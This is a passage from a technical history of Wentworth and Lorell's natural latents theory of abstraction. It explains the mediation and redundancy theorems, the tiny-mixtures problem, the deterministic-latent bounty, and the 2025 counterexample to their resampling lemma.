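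A reader also asked how the theorem could single out particular objects if the regions can be drawn anywhere. Wentworth replied that Λ is the full collection of abstractions at a given scale, and that he expected different choices of region to give roughly the same Λ. Splitting that collection into separate concepts, he said, was another part of the theory.

### Which variables?

All these definitions start from a list of variables X₁, …, Xₙ. The resampler redraws them one at a time, a minimal latent makes them independent given its value, and a network links them. In March 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that choosing a different list for the same system can lead to completely different abstractions.

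Their example concerns two particles that are either both on the right or both on the left. Suppose, for illustration, that a coin toss places both particles around a point one metre to the right or one metre to the left, and that each has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Either position reveals the side, so the two positions share almost exactly one bit of information. The same particles can also be described by their centre of mass and their separation. The centre of mass still reveals the side, but the separation carries no information about it, because the side shifts both particles equally. Since the normal errors are equal, these two variables are exactly independent and share no information. Both pairs of variables describe the system completely, and physicists use both.

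Wentworth replied that physics strongly favors one list of variables. Influences travel locally, so each small patch of space and time should have its own variable. A variable that mixes the states of five patches far from one another makes little sense, and an animal's senses wouldn't deliver the patches in that mixed form. Each patch can still be described in different ways, but relabeling a variable's values doesn't change mutual information.

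His solution for variables that are close together was to redraw small groups of them at once. In the example, this means redrawing both particles together. The side then does not count as redundant under either description, unless something else has recorded it.

Jenner remained sceptical. He thought it very reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it. If there are a thousand particles in the example, every position reveals the side, but in Jenner's description only the centre of mass does. Redrawing a few variables at a time therefore preserves the side if the variables are positions, but erases it if they are Jenner's. He also pointed out that a series of small rearrangements, each involving only a few neighbouring variables, can add up to one that involves a great many.

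A physicist who works on splitting quantum states into branches commented that the same problem arises there, and that several researchers solve it as Wentworth does, by starting from spatial locality. Locality rules out mixing distant patches of space, which may be enough for a gear or a gas. It is less clear that it settles Jenner's case. Locality is a reason to start from patches of space rather than particles, and a particle's position isn't a fact about any one patch, so it gives no obvious reason to choose positions over a centre of mass.

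Locality also doesn't help with concepts like "pencil". Asking what a thousand pencils have in common requires a list with one variable per pencil, and whoever writes that list must already be able to recognise pencils. The number three raises a similar problem. A reader gave the example of a rug, a sweater and a bottle on a floor, and noted that one cannot tell from any single object that there are three. The variables would have to be sets of objects, and choosing those sets again requires having the concept in mind.

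The critics also objected that mutual information does not measure how hard the information is to extract, a problem that locality cannot solve. If every patch of a gear carried the rotation speed in the same unbreakable code, all the definitions would count the speed as redundant, though nobody could learn it from any patch. Wentworth agreed that the theory had to deal with representation and said this had been his main work for the previous month.

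### What natural latents kept

When Wentworth and Lorell presented natural latents, they wrote that the new framework handled approximation well and that this had been "a major piece missing previously". They kept the condition from minimal latents that the parts are independent given the latent, and the condition from resampling that the latent can be recovered with a part missing. But they made these separate requirements, each with its own error in bits, so a die rolled a finite number of times can come close to meeting both. The definition no longer included nested blankets, infinite limits, a network of neighbours or the sampler, although a theorem of October 2025 later used a brief form of the sampler to construct latents.

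The theory still started from a given list of variables. In their September 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell assume that two agents divide the observed data into the same parts, and prove conditions under which one agent's latents are a function of the other's.

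## Natural latents, 2023 to 2024

Wentworth and Lorell introduce natural latents with an art project. Alice draws random green and purple lines. She copies the picture, erases the purple lines from the copy and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines account for everything the two pictures have in common, because Alice's purple lines are independent of Bob's. Either picture alone also shows all the green lines. Someone who wants to use Alice's picture to predict Bob's therefore needs to remember only the green lines.

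### Mediation and redundancy

The formalism, published at the end of 2023, starts with only a joint distribution P(X) over some observed variables. A latent is a rule P(Λ|X) for drawing a value of Λ from the data. For a coin of unknown bias, the rule gives the distribution over the bias that someone should hold after seeing the flips. Two people who agree on P(X) can differ only in the rules they use.

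With two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: the variables are independent given Λ, so I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0.
- Redundancy: either variable alone gives as much information about Λ as both together, so I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = 0 and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = 0.

Two separate chunks of a gas show how the conditions constrain a variable in opposite ways. A mediator must contain everything the chunks share, but it may contain more. Temperature and pressure together form a mediator, and so do temperature, pressure and the result of an unrelated die roll, or the complete state of one chunk. A redund may contain only what each chunk fully reveals on its own, though it can leave some of that out, as does a single bit that records whether the gas is hotter than 50°C. Temperature and pressure meet both conditions, up to a tiny error.

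The error in each condition is measured in bits. The three errors are ε_med = I(X₁;X₂|Λ), ε₁ = I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and ε₂ = I(Λ;X₁|X₂). Λ is an approximate natural latent if all three are small.

With more variables, mediation requires all of them to be independent given Λ. Redundancy requires that leaving out any one variable loses no information about Λ, so I(Λ;Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ) = 0 for every i. This is weaker than requiring each variable alone to reveal Λ. A three-legged dog gives a misleading idea of dogs in general, but dropping it from a sample of a thousand loses little information about them. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent strong if each variable alone does reveal it. They often obtain strong latents by choosing larger parts as the variables, such as two random groups of a thousand dogs.

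### Why a mediator contains every redund

The central theorem concerns a mediator M and a redund R, which need not be the same latent. If R and M are independent given the data X, then

I(X;R|M) = 0

so someone who knows M learns nothing more about the data from R. Wentworth and Lorell picture M as a pipe between X₁ and X₂. Both ends contain the information in R, and it could have got there only through the pipe.

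The exact proof is short. Fix a value m of the mediator. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given m, any value of X₁ that can occur with m can occur together with any value of X₂ that can occur with m. The possible pairs therefore form a complete grid, with no gaps. Redundancy means that for every possible pair

P(R|x₁,x₂) = P(R|x₁) = P(R|x₂)

Moving along a row of the grid changes x₂ but not x₁, so the distribution of R stays the same. It also stays the same along a column, where x₁ changes but x₂ does not. One move of each kind is enough to get from any cell to any other, so R has the same distribution everywhere on the grid. Because R depends on M only through the data, R also has this distribution given m alone. Once m is known, learning which cell the data are in therefore adds nothing about R. The same argument works for more than two variables by changing them one at a time.

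For the approximate version, split the quantity of interest in two:

I(X;R|M) = I(X₁;R|M) + I(X₂;R|X₁,M)

Since R and M are independent given X, the chain rule gives I(R;X₂,M|X₁) = I(R;X₂|X₁) = ε₁. The last term above is one part of this quantity, so it is at most ε₁. In the same way, I(X₁;R|X₂,M) is at most ε₂. The remaining term satisfies

I(X₁;R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + I(X₁;R|X₂,M) ≤ ε_med + ε₂

and adding the two bounds gives

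I(X;R|M) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂

Here ε_med is the mediator's error, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the redund's. Wentworth and Lorell derived their bound by manipulating diagrams and adding up the errors at each step, which makes it twice as large as the one above. In their example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Alice and Bob each flip the coin 1,000 times and take the median of their flips, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Bob's flips leave 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's median, mostly from cases where the bias is close to one half. Their theorem then implies that the bias contains everything Alice's median reveals about the flips, to within 0.12 bits. They leave reducing this to 0.058 as an exercise. The bound above gives 0.058 directly, because Alice's median is an exact function of her own flips and the bias is an exact mediator.

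With n variables, the same steps give a bound of n − 1 times the mediation error plus the sum of all n redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell's bound also grows with the number of variables, and they recommend splitting a large system in half and using the two-variable theorem.

The theorem fails without the assumption that R and M are independent given the data. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent coin tosses, R is a third independent toss, and M records whether R matches X₁. R is a redund because neither X₁ nor X₂ carries any information about it. M is a mediator because X₁ and X₂ are still independent given M. But given M, R determines X₁, so R adds one bit of information about X₁.

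Wentworth and Lorell avoid such cases by resampling, which replaces a latent's value with a new one drawn from P(Λ|X) using fresh randomness. The new latent has the same joint distribution with the data, so it is still natural, but it is independent of other latents given the data.

### What two agents have in common

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund. Because it is a redund, any other mediator contains everything it reveals about the data, so it is the smallest mediator. Because it is a mediator, it contains everything any other redund reveals about the data, so it is the largest redund. Wentworth and Lorell call these properties minimality and maximality.

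If Bob also has a natural latent for the same data, the theorem applies in both directions. I(X;Λ_A|Λ_B) and I(X;Λ_B|Λ_A) are both within the error bound, so neither latent adds much information about the data to the other. In this sense, the two agents have the same concept. Alice's latent is translatable even if Bob's isn't natural, as long as X₁ and X₂ are independent given his. His latent then contains what hers reveals about X₁ and X₂, though it may contain much else.

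*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, a post from October 2024, adds the converse. Two agents, Alice and Bob, study the same spreadsheet, with a feature in each column, and make the same predictions about new rows. The features must be independent given each agent's latent, and Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent contains hers whatever model he has. Bob might use all the columns except one as his latent, so Alice's must be redundant, by the argument Wentworth used for minimal latents in 2022. Alice can therefore have this guarantee only if her latent is natural.

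Whether the converse holds depends on which models Bob may use. If both agents explain ten flips of a coin by its bias, they can translate perfectly, although ten flips are too few to make the bias a natural latent. Alice needs redundancy only because she wants a guarantee of translation for every model Bob might have, including unusual ones. The theorem also gives no guarantee if Bob's latent leaves much of the dependence between the features unexplained.

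### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin has either a 40 or a 60 percent chance of heads, with equal probability. X₁ and X₂ are two equally long blocks of flips, and Λ is the bias, which has one bit of entropy. Mediation holds exactly, because the blocks are independent once the bias is known. The redundancy error is the information that one block adds about the bias when the other is already known.

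| Flips in each block | Information in one block about the bias | Redundancy error | Information the blocks share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 bits | 0.18 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 100 | 0.92 bits | 0.07 bits | 0.84 bits |
| 1,000 | 1.00 bits | under 0.000000001 bits | 1.00 bits |

Someone who sees six heads in ten flips should give only a 69 percent probability to the higher bias and would learn nearly as much from ten more flips, so redundancy fails badly. The empty latent, which contains no information, is closer to being natural than the bias is. It satisfies redundancy exactly, and its mediation error is only the 0.07 bits that the blocks share, while the two redundancy errors for the bias add up to 0.35 bits.

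With 100 flips in each block, the ranking reverses, since the errors for the bias add up to 0.15 bits and the empty latent leaves 0.84 bits unexplained. With 1,000 flips, the expected numbers of heads are 400 and 600, and random variation is around 15 either way. Either block is then enough to identify the bias, so any agent's latent that makes the blocks independent must determine the bias almost perfectly.

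Longer blocks don't always remove the error. If the bias can be any number between 0 and 1, a second block of the same length always halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias whether the blocks have a thousand flips or a million. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias as a natural latent over two blocks of 500 flips, because either block gives a reasonably precise estimate. By the theorem's measure, each redundancy error is then about half a bit, while all 1,000 flips carry roughly 4.4 bits about the bias. The error becomes a smaller share of that total as the blocks grow, but only because the total keeps rising.

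Recording less about the bias, as the median does, can reduce the redundancy error. But two blocks of 1,000 flips share nearly four bits of information, and a one-bit median can account for at most one of them, so mediation fails.

### Finite systems

The complaint in 2023 was that the earlier theorems concerned only infinite limits. The new theorem applies to systems of any size, and its conclusion depends on three measurable errors. The two-bit message in which the Telephone Theorem singled out nothing illustrates the difference. At each step, the fragile bit has a 10 percent chance of flipping and the durable bit has a one in ten million chance. Let X₁ be the original message, X₂ the message after 100 steps, and Λ the durable bit of the original. The mediation error is negligible because the fragile bit has been scrambled, and the redundancy error is about 0.0002 bits. After 10,000 steps,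 the redundancy error is still only 0.01 bits. After 100 million steps, the durable bit has been lost too, and the empty latent is natural.

Wentworth and Lorell describe the general pattern as timescale separation. If part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same over a given period while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed, that part is an approximate natural latent between the states at the start and end of the period. This also covers the plateaus that Chan, Lang and Jenner had suggested studying. It addresses the complaint about infinite limits, although anyone using the theorem still has to choose the period.

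The definition also no longer mentions a network of neighbours or a distance. X₁ and X₂ can be two places, two moments or two groups of dogs. But distance often still matters when choosing the parts. In the grid model of a magnet, neighbouring atoms stay correlated even given the direction most atoms point, so the individual atoms have no natural latent. Large chunks some way apart do have one, which is the majority direction. If the atoms influence one another only weakly, distant chunks are nearly independent and the empty latent is natural instead. Wentworth and Lorell define a phase change as a change like this one, where the natural variables themselves differ and not only their values.

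For concepts like "dog", one also has to know which objects to include. Wentworth and Lorell compare this with clustering algorithms, which alternate between assigning points to clusters and estimating each cluster's properties until neither changes. A reader objected that someone who clusters animals by fur, bark and genome must already know what matters about dogs. Wentworth replied that two equations can each define one unknown in terms of the other and still have only a few solutions. He agreed that the choice of features is a separate problem, but expected most sets of varied features to give the same clusters, which is an empirical claim about animals that the theorem doesn't support.

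The theory also no longer includes the exponential form from the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois work, and the proof above shows why that form is hard to recover. If every pair of values had positive probability, the grid would cover all the data without any mediator, and R would have the same distribution whatever the data. An exact natural latent would then carry no information, and X₁ and X₂ would have to be independent. A useful exact natural latent therefore requires that some combinations never occur, such as one half of a gas being hot while the other is cold. The Hammersley-Clifford theorem, the standard route to the exponential form, does not apply to distributions with such gaps. Wentworth and Lorell kept the maximum-entropy form as a conjecture, since it seems to appear wherever physics has natural latents, and asked whether the exceptions might fall into a few classes.

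### Noise inside the latent

The theorem limits only what one latent adds about the data, so a latent can also contain unrelated information. For a coin flipped a thousand times, one natural latent is the bias, another is the bias together with the roll of an unrelated die, and a third is the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on a particular day. All three carry the same information about the flips, but nobody can compute the rainfall from the die roll. Alice can be sure only that her latent is a stochastic function of Bob's, meaning that one can produce it from his by adding noise unrelated to the data.

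The independence assumption weakens the guarantee further. If Alice's latent has some side connection to Bob's, she must resample it before the theorem applies, and the guarantee then covers the new copy, not her original latent. When Wentworth and Lorell rewrote their paper in 2025, they said this had left an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything in the earlier version.

Removing the noise from a latent can break the conditions that make it natural. Suppose we replace the unknown bias of a die with the exact frequencies observed in 1,000 rolls. Anyone who knows these frequencies and 999 of the rolls can work out the last roll, so redundancy fails by the full entropy of a roll, about 2.6 bits for a fair die. Mediation also fails, because the rolls are not independent given the exact totals. A value drawn at random from the distribution of the bias given the rolls avoids both problems,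 because the randomness obscures the last few digits that would reveal the missing roll. An addendum of June 2024 proved that if the data nearly determine two natural latents, each latent nearly determines the other. This result led to the deterministic version of the theory.

### Systems with no natural latent

Exact natural latents exist only under the same narrow condition as exact minimal latents, and many systems don't have a good approximate one. For two fair coins that match 90 percent of the time, the empty latent leaves all 0.53 shared bits unexplained. The first coin, used as a latent, is a perfect mediator, but the second coin leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. A better candidate is a hidden bit that each coin copies with a 5.3 percent chance of error. The coins are independent given this bit, but the two redundancy errors are 0.17 bits each, or 0.34 in total, which is too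 large for the theorem to guarantee much about what another agent must know.

Wentworth and Lorell explain the same difficulty with three flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. A latent that can be recovered from any single flip can hold at most one bit, and that bit must be nearly the same as the first flip. But the other two flips don't determine the first flip, and they are not independent of each other given it. So no latent works, even though the bias is plainly the right explanation.

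Grouping many flips into blocks solves the problem for coins because there are always more flips, but this doesn't work for a system with only a few noisy parts. The theorem doesn't establish how common natural latents are in the real world, which is an empirical question close to the abstractability claim of 2021. One reviewer, who thought the 2023 post deserved to become a classic, listed as an open question which environments contain many natural latents. The reviewer also noted that Wentworth and Lorell seemed to have had trouble building useful applications.

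### Tiny mixtures

The theorem assumes that both agents have exactly the same distribution over the data, but real agents who have seen different things will agree only roughly. In June 2024, Wentworth showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that the natural latents of two distributions need not contain nearly the same information, even when the KL divergence between the distributions is small.

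The construction uses a communication line that carries a million bits. X₁ is the input, a random string of a million bits, and X₂ is the output. There are two simple hypotheses about the line:

- P₀: the line is perfect, so X₂ = X₁. The message itself is an exact natural latent.
- Q₀: the line is broken, so X₂ is another random string, independent of X₁. The empty latent is exactly natural.

Alice is almost certain that the line works, and Bob is almost certain that it is broken, but each leaves a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ for the other hypothesis:

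P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰)·P₀ + 2⁻⁵⁰·Q₀

Q = 2⁻⁵⁰·P₀ + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰)·Q₀

A draw from P almost always has X₁ = X₂. Alice gives such a pair a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and Bob gives it a probability 2⁵⁰ times smaller, so the KL divergence from P to Q is about 50 bits. A draw from Q almost always has X₁ ≠ X₂. Alice gives such a pair a probability 2⁵⁰ times smaller than Bob does, so the divergence from Q to P is also about 50 bits. Both divergences are small compared with a million bits.

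Under P, the latent can be X₁ itself. It satisfies mediation exactly and redundancy almost exactly, because the output fails to reveal the million-bit input with probability only 2⁻⁵⁰, for an expected loss of about 2⁻³⁰ bits, or a billionth of a bit. Under Q, the latent can be empty. It satisfies redundancy exactly, and its mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ share under Q, also about a billionth of a bit. Both agents therefore have natural latents with errors of at most about a billionth of a bit, but Alice's contains a million bits about the data and Bob's contains none. If Alice adopted Bob's distribution and kept her latent, its redundancy error would rise from a billionth of a bit to nearly a million bits.

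The gap can be made arbitrarily large. For a line of N bits and a weight of 2⁻ᵏ on the other hypothesis, the errors are about N/2ᵏ, the divergence is about k bits, and the latents differ by N bits. Raising k from 50 to 100 roughly doubles the divergence but allows a line 2⁵⁰ times as long with the same errors, so no bound proportional to the divergence can hold.

Part of the trouble is that more than one latent satisfies Alice's conditions. Consider a latent that equals the message if X₁ = X₂ and the word "different" otherwise. It is as natural as X₁ under P, and it is also natural under Q, where it almost always takes the value "different". Even if the two hypotheses were equally likely, its redundancy error would be one bit in each direction, because one can't tell from the input alone whether the line worked. So this latent works for both agents, but Alice's conditions, judged by her own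 distribution, don't favor it over X₁.

The post suggests requiring natural latents to be robust to updates of this kind. One candidate is a latent obtained by redrawing each variable given the others. In the example, the two agents' versions still differ by about a million bits in how much information they contain, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. A July 2024 addendum proved a bound of this type for any two distributions. Wentworth called it mediocre because it grows with the number of variables. In August 2024, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* proved that if a latent stays natural as the weights in a mixture change, it is natural for each distribution in the mixture.

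The other proposals were to replace the KL divergence as the measure of closeness, or to define natural latents with respect to one true distribution that both agents are trying to learn. Wentworth was reluctant to give up the KL divergence, because he hoped to connect the theory to thermodynamics, which uses the same quantities.

Several readers doubted that the example showed a flaw. One compared it to a new paper whose short, decisive experiment persuades neuroscientists to switch theories. The paper contains very little information compared with a brain, yet it should change the concepts they use. The same reader argued that a sensible agent would keep a separate model of each hypothesis, with a probability for each, rather than look for one latent over the mixture. Another reader expected sudden changes, as in a phase change, and would worry only if they were common.

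This reply is persuasive in the example, where both agents know the two hypotheses and disagree only about the odds. It helps less when an agent does not know that its distribution is a mixture. The definition does not require the agent to look for the mixture's components, and there can be many with very low weight.

In October 2024, *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* still described tiny mixtures as the main remaining loophole, but noted that the agents could settle such disagreements by experiment. In the example, one message would be enough. If the output differs from the input, Alice must conclude that the line is broken, and if they match, Bob must conclude that it works, since a broken line would produce a match with probability 2⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. But the disagreement persists for as long as the agents cannot observe both ends of the line.

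## Noisy and deterministic latents, 2024 to 2026

The stochastic theorem allows Alice's latent to contain noise that nobody can work out from Bob's. In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell dealt with this in 2024 by tightening one of the two conditions. Mediation stays as it was, but redundancy now requires each part of the data to determine the latent almost completely:

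H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε₁ and H(Λ|X₂) ≤ ε₂

The stochastic version limits only I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂). The difference between the two is the latent's own noise, meaning whatever uncertainty about it remains after someone has seen all the data:

H(Λ|X₁) = I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + H(Λ|X₁,X₂)

If the latent is a coin's bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu, the last term includes the full entropy of the rainfall, so this latent no longer meets the deterministic conditions. The last term is never negative, so any latent that meets the deterministic conditions also meets the stochastic ones, with equal or smaller errors.

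### The cleaner guarantee

Let M be a mediator and R a redund in the deterministic sense. Then

H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂)

so the uncertainty about the redund, for someone who knows the mediator, is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* translates both the stochastic and the deterministic theorem from Wentworth and Lorell's diagrams into ordinary information theory, and in that language the proof is short. Start by splitting the uncertainty in two:

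H(R|M) = H(R|M,X₁) + I(R;X₁|M)

Extra knowledge never raises uncertainty on average, so H(R|M,X₁) is at most H(R|X₁). As in the stochastic proof, the other term is at most I(X₁;X₂|M) + I(R;X₁|M,X₂). Here, I(R;X₁|M,X₂) is at most H(R|X₂).

The proof doesn't require R and M to be independent given the data. The counterexample to the stochastic theorem used a coin toss unrelated to the data as its redund, which the new definition rules out. If each part alone determines R, the proof needs only two parts, so the bound no longer grows with the number of parts.

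In Wentworth and Lorell's example of a coin flipped in two batches of 1,000, someone who knows the bias has at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. Low conditional entropy implies that some function gives the right answer with high probability, though the 2024 post deliberately avoided claiming this. By a standard inequality, the best guess is wrong with probability at most half the entropy in bits, so anyone who knows the bias can guess the median with an error rate below 3 percent.

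If Alice and Bob both have deterministic natural latents, the theorem applies in both directions, and each latent nearly determines the other. So a deterministic natural latent is unique, apart from small errors and a choice of labels.

Wentworth and Lorell knew in 2024 that the deterministic version was cleaner, but they used the stochastic one in their paper for the proceedings of ILIAD, an alignment conference. They later explained that they had worried more about generality than elegance, because a cleaner theorem is of little use if real systems don't meet its conditions.

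Their worry was reasonable, since the most familiar latents in statistics are noisy. A reader of *$500 Bounty Problem* imagined a coin with its exact bias printed on a label. Someone tosses it 200 times and counts the heads, then does the same again. The two counts are independent given the label, but nobody can work out all its digits from 200 tosses. The reader suggested keeping only the label's first bit, which shows whether the bias is above or below one half. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the approximate errors in bits are as follows.

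| Latent | Mediation error | Each redundancy error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bias (stochastic conditions) | 0 | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| Which half of the range (deterministic) | 1.86 | 0.09 | 2.0 |
| Which quarter (deterministic) | 1.06 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Which eighth (deterministic) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.6 |

The first bit of the bias is a good redund but a poor mediator, because two people who know only that the bias is above one half can still learn a lot from each other's counts. Finer rounding mediates better, but each count determines the latent less well. The best of these roundings has about 1.6 times the total error of the exact bias. If every noisy natural latent could be rounded with a similar increase in error, the deterministic conditions would lose almost no generality.

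### The conjecture and the bounty

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with small errors, a deterministic one exists for the same data with errors at most a modest constant times larger. On 21 April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. In May they offered up to $1,000 for the related problem of whether an approximately deterministic maximal redund always exists.

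The exact case, where a natural latent has no errors, is easy. The possible pairs of X₁ and X₂ can be sorted into blocks so that each value of X₁, and each value of X₂, belongs to only one block, and X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block. The block's label is then a natural latent that can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone. When small errors are allowed, the blocks can overlap slightly everywhere, and there may be no obvious place to draw the boundaries.

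One reader gave the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects both whether the mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, the mirror gives no further information about the skin. Once you have seen the mirror, the skin tells you almost nothing more about the temperature. But the mirror doesn't reveal the exact temperature, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent and not a deterministic one. The conjecture says that some coarser variable is a deterministic natural latent, and the authors suggested that here it would roughly be whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs. Another reader noticed that this requires the mirror and the skin to change at about the same temperature.

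### The proof of August 2025

On 22 August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* and closed the bounty. They claimed that if all three errors of a stochastic natural latent are at most ε, there is a deterministic one whose errors are at most 9ε. The proof first uses resampling to make one error exactly zero and then optimises the latent until no noise remains.

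The resampling draws a new latent, Λ′, from P(Λ|X₂). Since Λ′ depends only on X₂, X₁ adds no information about it once X₂ is known, so one redundancy error is zero. The other redundancy error is I(Λ′;X₂|X₁). According to a lemma Wentworth and Lorell had posted the day before in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, this error is at most 9ε.

To limit the mediation error, they used a symmetry. Each of the three conditions for a natural latent says that one of the variables X₁, X₂ and Λ makes the other two independent. After resampling, the joint distribution is

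P(X₂) · P(X₁|X₂) · P(Λ|X₂)

Keeping Λ and X₂ fixed and redrawing X₁ from P(X₁|X₂) gives the same distribution. The lemma therefore also applies with X₁ as the latent, so the mediation error is at most 9ε.

The optimisation step uses a latent that is no worse than Λ′ on any of the three errors and is Pareto optimal, meaning that none of its errors can be reduced without increasing another. Wentworth and Lorell minimised a weighted sum of the errors, set its derivatives to zero, and concluded that if two values of such a latent can both occur with the same value of X₂, those values give identical predictions about X₁. Merging them therefore increases none of the errors. Once all such values are merged, each value of X₂ occurs with only one value of the latent, so the latent is a function of X₂. Its errors are 0, 9ε and 9ε. The proof shows that an optimal latent exists but doesn't construct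 it.

The lemma's own proof also has three stages. It first replaces Λ with a variable that equals Λ with a small probability z and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error by z and leaves their ratios unchanged, so it seemed enough to prove the lemma for extremely small errors. For two distributions that are very close, the KL divergence is nearly proportional to the square of the Hellinger distance, which is the straight-line distance between the lists of the square roots of their probabilities. The proof then connects the two distributions being compared by a path with three legs, each at most √ε long, so the path is at most 3√ε long and its square is at most 9ε.

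The authors estimated from computed examples that the true factor was about 4 for redundancy alone, and about 1 if they also counted the mediation error. They planned to largely abandon stochastic natural latents and called the result a foundation for nearly all their future work on the subject. They also saw a practical use for the theorem, which would imply that whenever each of three variables makes the other two independent, the same underlying quantity can be read off each of them. Such triples are fairly easy to search for in a dataset.

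### The paper of September 2025

Wentworth and Lorell thought they could now write the paper they had wanted to write a year earlier. They posted it on 4 September 2025, using the deterministic definition throughout.

The paper keeps the earlier setting, in which two agents agree about the data and each uses a mediator as its latent. Its central theorem, which Wentworth and Lorell call Mediator Determines Redund, is the inequality for H(R|M) above with somewhat larger error terms. They use it to derive stronger forms of minimality and maximality, in which a natural latent is a function of every mediator and every redund is a function of a natural latent. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

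The other main theorem answers the question posed in the paper's abstract. Alice can guarantee that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's if and only if Λ is natural. The "if" direction follows from minimality. The "only if" direction uses their 2024 argument, in which Bob may choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. If Alice's guarantee holds to within ε for both choices, then H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are both at most ε, as the redundancy conditions require.

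This theorem is the basis for the claim that the natural latent conditions are the most general ones that guarantee translation "absent further constraints", that is, whatever mediator Bob uses. In the ILIAD version, Wentworth and Lorell also claim necessary and sufficient conditions. The two claims don't conflict, because the ILIAD conditions guarantee only a stochastic function rather than a function, a weaker guarantee that more latents can satisfy.

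None of these theorems depends on the August proof, because their proofs start with a deterministic natural latent and use only the rules of entropy. The paper needed the August result for a claim in its introduction, that the deterministic definition could be used "without sacrificing generality". If the result holds, someone who finds a noisy natural latent in a dataset knows that a deterministic one also exists and can apply the theorems to it. Otherwise, the theorems are still correct but might not apply to the latents that people find in practice. After the August proof failed, Wentworth and Lorell added a note to the introduction that the problem was open again and left the theorems unchanged.

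### The counterexample

In mid-October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood reported that the lemma was false. They had been trying to improve its constant in a project with Dovetail, a research group, but a numerical search kept finding distributions that broke the bound. Gillen at first blamed a rounding error in his code, as Wentworth and Lorell had when they met similar cases. Gillen and Harwood ruled out rounding error with software that calculates with exact expressions, and posted a distribution in which the redundancy error after resampling was more than ten times the larger of the two original errors.

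A simplified version of their example has two binary variables and a binary latent.

| X₁, X₂ | Probability | Λ | Λ′, redrawn from X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5 | fair coin toss | fair coin toss |
| 1, 1 | 0.499999 | always 0 | always 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.000001 | always 0 | fair coin toss, almost exactly |

Before resampling, X₂ adds nothing about Λ once X₁ is known, so that redundancy error is zero. The other one is about 0.000001 bits and comes from the rare case in the last row, where X₂ wrongly suggests a coin toss. After resampling, X₂ predicts Λ′ perfectly well, but the error for X₁ is about 0.0000097 bits, which is 9.7 times the larger original error. The factor gets worse as the last row becomes rarer. If that row has a probability of 10⁻¹², the factor is about 20, and at 10⁻³⁰ it is about 50. No constant can work, whether 9 or 9 million. (The lemma assumes that every combination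 has a positive probability, but one can give the missing combinations such tiny probabilities that the errors hardly change.)

The problem is the combination X₁ = 1 and Λ = 1, which never occurs in the original distribution but occurs in half of the rare cases after resampling. Someone who sees only X₁ = 1 gives Λ′ = 1 a probability of one in a million, while someone who sees X₂ = 0 gives it one half. The log ratio averaged in the KL divergence is therefore about 19 bits whenever the combination occurs. The original errors are averages over the original distribution, so keeping them small doesn't limit this contribution. A reader later explained more generally that the lemma assumes a bound on an average under one distribution but draws a conclusion about an average under another, which may give far more probability to cases that are rare or absent under the first.

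The mistake in the lemma's proof is in the scaling. Approximating the divergence by Hellinger distance requires the two probabilities being compared to have a ratio close to one. Multiplying both by z brings them closer together but doesn't change their ratio. If the two probabilities of some value of the latent are 0.8 and 0.0008, for example, that value's contribution to the divergence is about three times what the approximation gives, and this remains true after both probabilities shrink by a factor of a billion.

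Wentworth first thought that more careful accounting might fix the step. After checking the code, he and Lorell agreed that the lemma was false and produced more extreme examples. In one family, the error grows by a factor that approaches 5(r+1)/11 as the rare probabilities go to zero, where r is the odds against Λ = 1 in the rare case. With r at 20 million, the limit is about nine million, but at the probabilities they used, around 10⁻⁹⁰, the factor is only about 137. They thought there was an over 80 percent chance that this was a "fundamental and fatal flaw" for a large part of their theory.

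That estimate reflects how much they had planned to build on the lemma. The theorems in the September paper still held, and the conjecture might still be true. Gillen had spent much of a week looking for a distribution with a good stochastic latent but no good deterministic one. In every case he tried, the deterministic error was within a factor of two of the stochastic error, so he expected the theorem could be repaired.

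### A different measure of error

One of the two repairs Wentworth and Lorell considered was to score a latent only by its predictions about the observed data, ignoring the latent's own distribution. Readers objected that the redundancy conditions would then be trivially true, and that a latent could score well on average even if its individual values gave bad predictions. Wentworth and Lorell agreed that this form didn't work for redundancy.

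They also proved, with some help from a language model, that part of the lemma survives. Let Q be the distribution one gets by redrawing the latent from X₁, S the one from X₂, and R the one from doing both in turn. Then

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S)

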